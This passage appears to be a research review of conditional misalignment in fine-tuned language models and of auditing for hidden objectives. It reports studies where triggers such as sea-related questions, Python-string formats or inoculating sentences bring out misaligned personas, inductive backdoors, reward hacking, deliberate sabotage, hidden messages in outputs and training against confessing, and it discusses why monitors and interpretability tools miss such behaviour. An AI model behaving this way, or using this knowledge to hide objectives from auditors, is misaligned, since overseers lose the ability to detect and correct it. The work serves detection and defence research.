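Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. All the fish and seafood recipes contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and all the others were safe. The researchers then asked the models eight standard test questions for emergent misalignment, each in a plain version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

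When fine-tuned on data with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip. It gave no misaligned answers to the same questions without the maritime context. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several questions without that context, even with only 10% poisonous recipes. Its misalignment was more frequent in maritime contexts but not limited to them.

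The safe and dangerous recipes differ in one respect, which makes the condition easy to learn. In another experiment, the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, which differs from code in almost every way. They then asked the usual questions, sometimes with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The table also includes two variations on this experiment.

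| Fine-tuning data | Cue | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | Python string | GPT-4o | At most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | Python string | GPT-4.1 | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | Python string | GPT-4o | At most 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | Python string | GPT-4.1 | At most 2.1% | 43.3% |
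| Insecure code requested for teaching | Question framed as class material | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Question framed as class material | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | Python string | GPT-4o | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

GPT-4o fine-tuned only on insecure code gives misaligned answers about 20% of the time on plain questions and 65% of the time when the prompt suggests coding. When a tenth of the data is benign chat, misalignment almost disappears on plain questions. It persists on prompts that suggest coding, where the rate is over 20% even when four-fifths of the data is benign. These rates are averages, and on some questions misalignment with a coding prompt peaked at an intermediate mixture, then fell as the share of insecure code grew.

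Cues other than the Python string also brought out misalignment. Putting the question in a code template or in the code of a web application did so, and a note that the user is a professional Python programmer had a more moderate effect. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern. When the team trained it on bad security advice instead of code, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

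The teaching data come from the original work on emergent misalignment, where they had seemed mostly harmless. GPT-4.1 still showed some misalignment, but only when given the right prompt, while GPT-4o showed almost none.

Some prompts make any model behave worse, fine-tuned or not. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) therefore proposes subtracting the prompt's effect on the original model:

$$\text{strength} = \big[T_{\text{tuned}}(P) - T_{\text{tuned}}(N)\big] - \big[T_{\text{original}}(P) - T_{\text{original}}(N)\big]$$

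Here $T$ is the rate of the unwanted trait, $P$ is the prompt with the cue and $N$ is a neutral prompt. The original GPT-4o gives no misaligned answers even when it has to answer in Python strings, so the correction leaves the strength at about 22 percentage points with 20% insecure code. The correction can matter a good deal elsewhere. In one of the paper's tests, certain prompts made even the original model write more poetically, and fine-tuning added only slightly to this.

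### Benign training afterward

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment may try to fix it with further training on benign examples. The last row of the table suggests that this mostly works. Dubiński and colleagues emphasize that after 10,000 benign examples, misaligned answers were still ten times as common with the cue as without it. But they sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from three training runs, so the cued rate of 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400, mostly to two of the questions. In DeepSeek, some cued misalignment remained even after about 43,000 benign examples. The behavior does survive, but the evidence that mixing data hides misalignment is much stronger than the evidence that later training does.

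In a more realistic case, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied models that had learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning in a production-like setting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models became misaligned more broadly, and safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests where the model acts as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

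In this case the condition is a whole kind of task. Agentic tasks might activate a hostile persona, or the persona might be active by default and safety training might have taught the model to suppress it in chats. Claude handles unfamiliar names in the second way, declining by default unless a familiar name suppresses the refusal. Both mechanisms would produce the same behavior in chats and agentic tasks, but only the second would make the persona appear on prompts that resemble neither.

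### Containment without good examples

Fine-tuning can confine misalignment to a context even when all the fine-tuning data is harmful. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open chat models with 8 to 14 billion parameters only on harmful medical advice. Every user prompt in the data ended with an instruction to respond between a start tag and an end tag. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when the test prompt included this instruction, and at most 1.0% of the time when it didn't. Models fine-tuned on harmful data without the tags gave misaligned answers to plain questions 9.5% to 23.5% of the time.

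Fine-tuning included no examples of good behavior, so it can't have taught these models to suppress the persona on prompts without the tags. More likely, the tags predicted the bad answers so well that fine-tuning changed little about how the models behaved without them, and the models kept the default behavior from their earlier chat training. Misalignment without the tags was higher for harmful financial advice, ranging from 6.25% to 16.25%.

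Saxena also reworded the triggers and concludes that the models respond to their meaning, unlike a classical backdoor.

| Trigger in training | Trigger in the test | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Respond only within start and end tags | The same | 21.8% |
| Respond only within start and end tags | Wrap the whole response between the tags | 11.2% |
| Respond only within start and end tags | Use the tags | 10.0% |
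| Begin with "it looks like a duck" | The same | 17.5% |
| Begin with "it looks like a duck" | "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% |
| Begin with "it looks like a duck" | "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% |

But every rewording kept either the tags or the word "duck", so a detector for those tokens could produce the same results. A better test would ask the model to put its answer between different markers, or to begin with a remark about geese. Tolerance of rewording also doesn't reliably distinguish these cases from backdoors, since Gaperon's French trigger usually still works when its Latin words are rearranged.

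### How an inoculating sentence becomes a cue

Developers sometimes have to train on data that contain a bad behavior along with something useful. As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) to use a system prompt during fine-tuning to ask for the bad behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant," and to remove the prompt when the model goes into use.

The reasoning is that training changes a model only to the extent that the model fails to predict the data. Suppose a model gives a piece of insecure code a probability of 1% under a normal prompt. Its error on that example, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability, is 4.6. If a malicious prompt raises the probability to 50%, the error falls to 0.7, so there is much less error for a general change of character to correct. The prompt has to make the behavior more likely, and Tan and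 colleagues found that only prompts with a suitable meaning work. They also anticipated the drawback that the model may learn to show the behavior whenever a contextual trigger is present.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious prompt. The models then gave misaligned answers under several innocent system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", up to 31% of the time. These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already found that "You write secure code" can bring the misalignment back, although it describes the opposite of what the model learned to do.

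An opposite instruction can also act as a cue because nothing in the training data required the model to distinguish it from the original. Every example included a short sentence about the assistant's character, and no example paired a similar sentence with good behavior. The model could therefore learn to react to the presence of such a sentence, or to a few words in it, without learning what the whole sentence means.

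The source of the training answers also matters. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, generated under a system prompt that asked for them. The inoculating sentence later brought out misalignment 21.6% of the time when the answers came from another model, and 11.6% when they came from GPT-4.1 itself. With GPT-4.1's own answers, neither an innocent variant of the sentence nor its opposite had any effect. These results match the reasoning about error, because a model's own answers are easier for it to predict.

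Training DeepSeek on written reasoning along with the answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helps by explaining why the answer is wrong. But the rate still fell to 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and left only the empty tags around it, so the content of the reasoning accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

These results may help explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in models that learned from their own outputs and wrote out their reasoning. However, the tests left out the inoculating sentence, so those figures don't measure how much misalignment the sentence could still bring out.

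### An invented word that leaks

An ordinary sentence shares words and meanings with many other prompts, so a made-up word might confine a persona to its context more tightly. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model. They trained the model on invented documents saying that AI systems may misbehave in a "quarantine" context marked by this token and are safe outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

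| What the test prompt says about the assistant | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 17% |
| It is in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| It is in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| It is in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave the same rates, 0% for risky advice and 2% for other misalignment, so the cues don't cause misbehavior by themselves. The effect of "sandbox" is stronger evidence than Saxena's rewordings for a condition based on meaning, because the word isn't part of the invented token. The model had probably connected the token with a general idea of a safe place for experiments. It is less clear that the model responds to the meaning of the rest of the sentence. When the team trained similar models by reinforcement learning, the models often still gave misaligned answers after a system prompt stating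 that they were not in the quarantine context.

A model can also attach misalignment to a cue the researchers weren't thinking about. In some reinforcement learning runs, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded the model both for risky advice and for obeying precise formatting instructions. Afterward, adding formatting instructions to a test question raised misalignment even without the token. Ordinary inoculation prompting mostly avoided this problem. The team tentatively suggests that an explicit request for bad advice predicts the bad advice so well that the formatting instructions add no predictive information.

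### A historical persona behind a format

In a later paper, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues deliberately planted a conditional persona in GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the model on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer. The model had to infer the character from these scattered facts. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format, which the researchers chose as the trigger. The fine-tuned model normally calls itself ChatGPT, but when a prompt asks for that format, it often takes on Hitler's identity and becomes broadly misaligned.

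In the paper's "inductive" backdoors, the trigger never appears in the fine-tuning data. A model can learn a Latin phrase or a code from repeated examples, but it has to infer an inductive backdoor's trigger using what it learned before fine-tuning. Searching the fine-tuning data for a recurring string therefore wouldn't find the trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to inoculate models against the Hitler persona with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The tests described here all used the unusual format, without which the models behaved normally. Models without inoculation said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation reduced this to nearly zero in most models when there was no system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the inoculating sentence was the system prompt. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in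 many cases. In most inoculated models, the persona therefore depends on both the format and the system prompt, much as the sleeper agent's insecure code depends on two conditions together.

Inoculation does not explain the effect of every cue in this experiment. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought out the persona in some inoculated models, but it also raised the persona's rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation. The inoculating sentence is much clearer evidence of inoculation's effect, because it raised the rate to nearly 100% in the inoculated models and lowered it to zero in the others.

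A different inoculating sentence, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have done, produced a much more exact trigger. With this sentence, the models called themselves Hitler 90% of the time, but deleting "well-known" or "20th-century" reduced the rate to zero. Some other prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 13% without making the models claim to be Hitler, so a single all-or-nothing persona evidently doesn't explain everything these models do.

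### One persona behind a gate

The simplest account of conditional misalignment is that fine-tuning adds a gate in front of a persona that the model already has. Suppose $v$ is the misalignment direction that separately fine-tuned models share, and $h_0(x)$ is the activation that the original model would have on prompt $x$. The account then says

$$h(x) = h_0(x) + g(x)\,v$$

where $g(x)$ is large when the cue is present and close to zero otherwise. In an unconditionally misaligned model, $g(x)$ would be large on nearly every prompt. The alternative is that the cue adds some other direction, which happens to lead to similar answers.

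If there is a gate, the projection on $v$ should rise with the cue before the model starts to answer. Removing $v$ should stop the misalignment while the cue is present, and adding $v$ should produce it without the cue. Nobody has reported these tests for the fish recipes, the mixtures with insecure code or the Hitler persona. These experiments provide only behavioral evidence on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because the researchers fine-tuned both models through OpenAI's service and saw only their outputs. OpenAI's team found the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o but did not measure it in these conditional models.

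Some evidence supports a common persona. Nadaf compared three misaligned versions of one open model, trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and found that they share a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 by chance. But none of the three was designed to show its persona only in certain contexts. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes the persona as a partly shared set of directions, not a universal axis. In its Qwen models, fine-tuning with LoRA moved the activations toward the persona direction, while fine-tuning all the weights moved them away from it. A search for one fixed $v$ could therefore miss a gated persona in some models.

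Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with and without a cue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as "persona: evil" or a rare word, and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. They then extracted an "evil" direction with the procedure of Chen et al. (2025) and projected the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model onto it. The projection rose sharply when the trigger was present and otherwise stayed near its baseline. Higher projections were associated with more malicious answers.

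A gate would produce this result, but so would almost any other mechanism that leads the model to write malicious text, so the measurement can't establish a gate. Su and colleagues averaged the activations over the model's response, when the model is already processing malicious text it has written. Their comparison of successful and failed jailbreaks has the same problem, because only the successful ones contain harmful answers. Nadaf's method of giving the model an identical response in both conditions would avoid this problem. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

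Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, avoided this problem by reading the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model responded. They trained two Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice with the malicious inoculating sentence. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculating sentence. They then tried many other system prompts and measured how close each one brought the model's activation to the average activation during inoculated training.

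The prompts that brought the model closest to this state tended to produce the most misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. For a measure of how similar the prompts were as text, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. The difference was greater for a harmless behavior, writing in capital letters, where the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for the activations and slightly negative for the text measure.

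The model's activations evidently predict which prompts will act as cues better than the prompts' wording does. But the test prompts included direct requests for bad advice, which might make even the original model misbehave, and the correlations don't correct for this. The text measure may also do badly on capitalization because it treats "always capitalize" and "never capitalize" as similar. Most importantly, similarity to a whole activation doesn't isolate a persona direction. Prompts could resemble the training context because they activate the same gate, the same persona, or both. Kwon and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

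Later work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) seems to bear on the alternative to a gate. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it shows that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations, and that models learn the broad one by default during fine-tuning. They think this supports a separation between the unconditional and conditional parts of misalignment. But whether misalignment is broad or narrow is a different question from whether it is conditional. A narrowly misaligned model gives bad advice about medicine and behaves well on everything else. A conditionally misaligned model becomes hostile about marriage, money and history when given the right cue. Since its misalignment is then broad, it should, if anything, use the broad direction.

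The gate account is therefore plausible but unproven. It fits what researchers know about Gaperon's triggers, which seem to connect a new detector to existing mechanisms for producing the output. It would also explain why benign training doesn't completely remove the misalignment. If the persona was in the model before fine-tuning, further training may leave it in place and only narrow the conditions that activate it.

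### Steps and slopes

A faintly sea-related prompt might produce less misalignment than a strongly sea-related one, but the fish experiment can't show this. Misalignment rates for the sea-themed questions range from 1.4% (planning a seafood dinner party) to 8.7%, but some questions bring out misalignment more easily than others. Testing this would require asking the same question in increasingly sea-related settings, such as a walk in the hills, a walk along a beach, a ferry trip and a day on a fishing boat.

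The other experiments mostly suggest that behavior changes gradually as the cue gets stronger. A note about a Python programmer has less effect than a page of code, and "sandbox" has less effect than "quarantine". But in O'Brien and colleagues' results for other misalignment, even the weakest of the three cues had half the effect of the strongest, and a fairly steep step might produce the same pattern. Kwon and colleagues' high rank correlations don't settle whether the change is gradual, because they depend only on the order of the prompts.

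Averages over several models can also hide an abrupt change in behavior. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the inoculated models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. The cue that stopped working when a single word was removed also looks like a case of abrupt change.

The low rates for fish give a clue about the internal state. When researchers sample 100 answers to the same question, the model starts each answer from essentially the same activations, because randomness enters only when response tokens are sampled. The persona therefore can't already be active at the start of some answers and inactive at the start of others. A rate of 8.7% means either that the state at the end of the prompt gives the persona a modest chance in every run, or that the persona takes hold partway through some answers as the model processes the first tokens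 it generated. Tracking the projection on a misalignment direction from token to token would show which of these happens.

### Conditional personas on the six properties

| Property | Judgment on conditional personas | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Often high in behavior, but related and even opposite prompts can act as cues | No internal detector tested on near-misses |
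| Shape of the response | Weaker cues often produce less misalignment; some cues work almost completely or not at all | No single cue strengthened in even steps |
| Kind of condition | Subjects, formats, general ideas and sometimes particular words | Rewordings that keep the important words |
| Separation of detection from behavior | Likely, since innocent sentences can bring out a hostile character | Nobody has isolated the part that detects the cue |
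| Causal role | Unknown inside the model | No test that removes a persona direction while the cue is present |
| Prior existence | Probably an old persona with a new link to the cue | No comparison of the same direction before and after conditional fine-tuning |

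## What the comparison implies for detecting hidden objectives

An auditor could look for a hidden objective the way researchers look for planted triggers, by finding an internal signal that separates the few prompts on which a model misbehaves from all the others. The auditor could instead look for a change in the model's character, as OpenAI's team did when it found the toxic persona feature. Researchers have only partly tested the assumptions behind each approach.

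### The argument from planted triggers

The case for relying on methods developed on backdoors goes as follows:

1. Planted triggers leave an internal mark that current methods can find.
2. A hidden objective would produce conditional behavior, as a planted trigger does.
3. Similar behaviors leave similar marks.
4. Methods that work on planted triggers would therefore find hidden objectives too.

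Anthropic's researchers don't draw this conclusion, though their sleeper-agent probes are some of the best evidence for the first premise. They see it as a key priority to find training environments in which deceptive models could arise on their own, and to create such models safely in the laboratory.

### How easily researchers find planted behaviors

The first premise is true of many planted triggers if the researcher has prompts containing the trigger. Success also depends on how the behavior got into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally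 often. They then tried to identify each model's quirk from its activations on unrelated prompts, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

On average, the oracle led an automated investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time. The rate was only 10.8% when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural objective might arise. It was 16.3% for models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's responses. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of their main results.

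These tests were harder than recognizing a triggered prompt because their prompts had nothing to do with food or submarines. An auditor who happened to ask about the navy might do better. Still, the first premise holds much better for some ways of planting a behavior than for others, and the most realistic method in this study was among the hardest to audit.

Training can also damage a model in ways that affect auditing tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 released models that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. On a conversation test, these models scored 85.7% as well as the original model. Retraining each one to follow the same rule with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, restored much of the lost performance. The models whose general abilities improved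 most also tended to become easier to audit with the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into scores for words.

They found a similar pattern in 19 of the models with harmless quirks, where the logit lens worked better on models that scored higher on a general knowledge test (rank correlation 0.76). Damage may therefore make a planted behavior harder to find, at least with this tool, whereas Szablewski and colleagues suspect that unnatural training data makes one easier to find. Because the errors run in both directions, we can't estimate the success rate on natural models by subtracting a fixed amount from the rate on planted ones.

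### Whether a hidden objective would be conditional

An objective could affect everything a model writes, but auditors would probably notice behavior that appears in most conversations. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that an automated investigator with only a chat interface reliably identified models that flatter users, promote themselves or try to form emotional bonds. Objectives that ordinary testing misses are therefore more likely to be conditional, which supports the second premise.

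An objective could also stay hidden because it affects each answer only slightly. One AuditBench behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Such a bias may not produce a large difference in rates between any two contexts, and a single answer would seldom reveal it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a model that deliberately does slightly worse work than it could. Each flaw would look like an honest mistake, so auditors might have to measure average performance over many tasks.

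Even a clearly conditional objective may depend on an opportunity to act rather than on a trigger phrase. This difference doesn't refute the argument, because researchers have also planted backdoors whose conditions depend on meaning, such as one triggered by questions about classical music. But Mahmoud and colleagues' shared backdoor features did not reliably suppress the one backdoor that their model had to generalize from examples, so the evidence for the first premise is weakest for the kind of condition that a hidden objective would probably have.

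### Whether similar behaviors leave similar marks

The third premise is the least secure, because similar behavior evidently doesn't guarantee a similarly readable mark. Szablewski and colleagues kept each quirk and its frequency nearly constant, but its readability still varied widely. When a second model learned the quirk from the first model's responses, the oracle's accuracy fell by 5 to 55 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had trained the first model.

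The marks left by planted and natural cases might be alike in some deeper way that current tools miss. That would support only the weaker conclusion that some future method might work on both.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools on behaviors that nobody had planted, such as the model's mistake about the random-number function. They gave another language model a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. It could consult an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. It predicted no better with any of the tools than from the transcript alone. This was true for two target models and three families of predicting model, and it remained true after several attempts to improve how the predictors used the tools.

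The researchers suggest that similar tools succeed on planted quirks because fine-tuning leaves something out of place in the activations. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. In natural cases, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter's name. The tools typically detected both this cause and the behavior, but almost never showed that one led to the other. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

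This is good evidence that success on planted quirks doesn't carry over to natural behaviors in general, though hidden objectives may be an exception. For example, if the travel assistant that secretly favors American Airlines represents the airline in its activations before anyone mentions one, an auditor could notice this in the same way as a secret word. This would work for a natural objective only if it is active on prompts that don't mention it, and these experiments don't show whether it would be. They also excluded steering and ablation, which would have been too close to the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict.

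### Different models, methods and outputs

Researchers have mostly studied planted triggers and traits separately, so differences between their results may have nothing to do with triggers or traits.

| | Planted triggers | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Gaperon, sleeper agents and small fine-tuned models | GPT-4o and open chat models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen |
| Where researchers read activations | Often one token at the end of the prompt | Often an average over a response or many prompts |
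| Main methods | Activation patching, probes, and SAEs tested on known triggers | Differences in means, model diffing and steering |
| Output | Another language, a fixed phrase or insecure code | Advice, opinions and tone, usually graded by another model |

Szablewski and colleagues provide evidence that such differences can change the results. Moving the same quirks from one small base model to another sometimes changed which training method produced the most readable version. Comparing each model with its original also revealed large differences between versions that did not appear when the oracle was given one model alone. An apparent contrast between triggers and traits could easily arise in the same way.

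AuditBench removes some of these confounds by applying the same tools to many behaviors in one base model. Some are broad dispositions such as flattery, and others appear only in certain contexts. But all the behaviors are planted, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of planting from the effect of the behavior.

A better comparison would start from one chat model that already flatters users in some conversations. Researchers could train one copy to flatter after a code word and another to flatter on a certain subject, then compare both with the original at the same layers and token positions. Because all three models would flatter, the comparison would show whether the trigger's representation is itself unusual or only seemed so because earlier studies trained triggers to produce French, a fixed phrase or insecure code.

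### Audits of planted objectives

In a blind audit, one team trains a model with a secret objective and another tries to discover it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), whose model exploits flaws in reward models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring responses that recommend films. They then used example responses and reinforcement learning to make it act on the biases and hide the objective.

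Four teams of people investigated the model, and three discovered the objective. Teams used SAEs, among other techniques, to look for revealing features among the model's active ones. These SAEs had an advantage because their training included the model's own activations and data. In the Gaperon models, too, the best results came from SAEs trained on text with extra examples of the triggers.

Automated investigators later attempted the same audit. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that a single investigation succeeded 13% of the time. The investigators tended to fixate on their early ideas, and combining findings from many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Success required both interpretability tools and a search through the training data. That search was unusually easy because the data contained documents that described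 the biases outright. The team also used this audit while developing its investigator, so the success rates may be too optimistic.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing reinforcement learning with DPO and leaving five biases out of that stage. After DPO, the model exploited those five biases more often too, so it seems to have learned something more general than a set of separate habits. They then looked for SAE features that were strongly active on the token that introduces the assistant's response. One of the top 20 was also active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it quoted a country's population in parentheses or urged the user to vote.

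This feature is active at particular moments, like a trigger detector, but connects many different behaviors, like a persona feature. It doesn't represent an obvious character, though. In the original model, it was mainly active on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who read only its usual description would have little reason to suspect a hidden objective. The researchers didn't run a blind audit and are unsure whether the feature would have helped. They also didn't report steering with it or ablating it, so it may only be a detector.

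AuditBench covers more objectives. Its automated investigator ran 16 times on each model with each tool. It made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which makes the model continue many pieces of text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

Tools that read or change activations helped most on models that had learned their behavior from invented documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised investigators' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger training against confessing, investigators with the tools did slightly worse than those without them.

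SAEs helped the investigator find one of the behaviors but not another. In the first case, the model expresses skepticism about proposals to regulate AI. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs by chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE, whose features for AI policy and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. Some other tools did better, with up to 15 successes. In the second case, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that work on activations helped to find this behavior. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. This tool helped because the invented users often claimed to work for Anthropic.

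The SAE tool read activations on 50 generic prompts, which probably explains part of this failure. A feature that activates only for an Anthropic researcher can't show up if none appears in the prompts. Even when a useful feature did appear, the investigator could miss its significance. For a model that cheats by writing the expected test results into its code, the SAE revealed features for the format of programming problems, and the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding.

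Treutlein and colleagues audited behavior without looking at activations. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Its summary and average scores clearly identified only one of the three sabotaging models, even though it had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two. Those transcripts had little effect on the averages because all five models often behaved erratically. A human auditor who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

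These audits show that auditors can find some planted objectives, and that SAEs sometimes help. But they only weakly support the conclusion of the argument from planted triggers, because the tools often fail even on planted objectives and none of the audits involved an objective that arose on its own. A model that deliberately concealed its objective from monitors could be even harder to audit.

### The argument from traits

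The rival argument treats a hidden objective as part of a model's character:

1. A recognizable character carries the objective.
2. A clean earlier model exists for comparison.
3. The test prompts bring the objective out.
4. The objective would therefore show as a shift along a trait direction.

Emergent misalignment meets all three conditions, and the approach works well there. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the same features rose so consistently that comparing one misaligned model with the original was enough to identify the most relevant ones.

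An auditor may not have a clean earlier model to compare against. Szablewski and colleagues found that their strongest results generally required a reference model, and noted that many of the most advanced models have no natural one. The earlier versions that developers keep partly solve this problem. But if the objective formed gradually during pretraining, the earlier version may contain it too, and subtracting one model's activations from the other's would remove the evidence.

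The assumption about prompts fails for the AuditBench model that favors Anthropic researchers, unless the auditor thinks to mention such researchers in the prompts. A supporter of the trait argument could point out that many planted quirks leave traces even on unrelated text. Wang, Bau and Wallace use these traces to measure how unnatural a planted model is. They compare its activations on the opening tokens of 10,000 web passages with those of a model without the quirk, convert the difference into words and count how many relate to the quirk. If they are right that a realistic model would produce few such words, an auditor can't count on finding them.

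### A calm model with an undisclosed goal

The premise about character is the most important one, and we can easily imagine a model for which it fails. Suppose a model advises companies on software. It is polite and accurate, and it refuses harmful requests, but it has acquired the goal of increasing use of one supplier's products. When several options are about equally good, it recommends that supplier's product and never mentions the preference.

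This description doesn't involve malice or sarcasm, so there is no obvious reason to expect the toxic persona feature to become more active. The Assistant Axis might not help either, because consultants are already close to the Assistant end. Keeping activations near the normal persona could therefore leave the goal unchanged. Several AuditBench models have similarly benign characters. One gives strong weight to animal welfare and withholds information that users might use to harm animals. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when its task appears to be producing training data.

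Supporters of the trait argument could treat deception as the trait to look for, and Wang and colleagues did find a separate deception feature in their reward-hacking model. But this approach requires the model to represent itself as hiding something, which may not be true of every model with an undisclosed goal. *Did you lie?* (2026) cautions that the version of Llama that learned to exploit reward-model biases may be unable to report its own objective. Before its training against confessing, that model could explain the biases quite clearly. The later training may have taught it to withhold this knowledge, or made the knowledge harder for it to use. A deception feature would be more likely to reveal the objective if the model is withholding what it knows.

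Another reply is that the character need not be evil. The software adviser might resemble a salesperson, and an auditor with a large library of character directions might notice a shift toward that role. But if the auditor checks 275 characters and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about three will appear to have shifted even in a harmless model. The auditor would also have to decide whether a shift toward a salesperson reflects a secret goal or just a more persuasive style.

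Changing the prompts may be a better test in this case. An auditor could swap the suppliers' names while keeping the product descriptions the same, and measure how often the recommendation follows the name. This method needs no trait direction, but the auditor has to suspect that the supplier affects the recommendation.

### One conversation in 10,000

Both approaches face a problem of numbers when the behavior is rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 shows it, and that a monitor has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of these conversations. It also flags 1% of ordinary ones. The probability that an alarm is right is

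$$P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%. In a million conversations, 100 show the behavior and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary conversations. For half of its alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. The best-known sleeper-agent probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. If its scores for triggered and untriggered prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, it would flag about 87% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, making it worse than the monitor in this example.

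Such a monitor can still narrow the search. About one in every 102 flagged conversations is a real case, compared with one in 10,000 conversations overall. The human auditor of the Claude saboteurs benefited from the same kind of filtering by concentrating on the highest-scoring transcripts.

Comparing the averages of two models avoids the problem of false alarms. The auditor no longer has to decide which conversations are bad, only whether one model scores higher than the other overall. Ordinary conversations that happen to score high occur in both models and mostly cancel out. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a new persona raises every score by $\delta$. With $n$ conversations from each model, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. For the shift to be three times this size, the auditor needs

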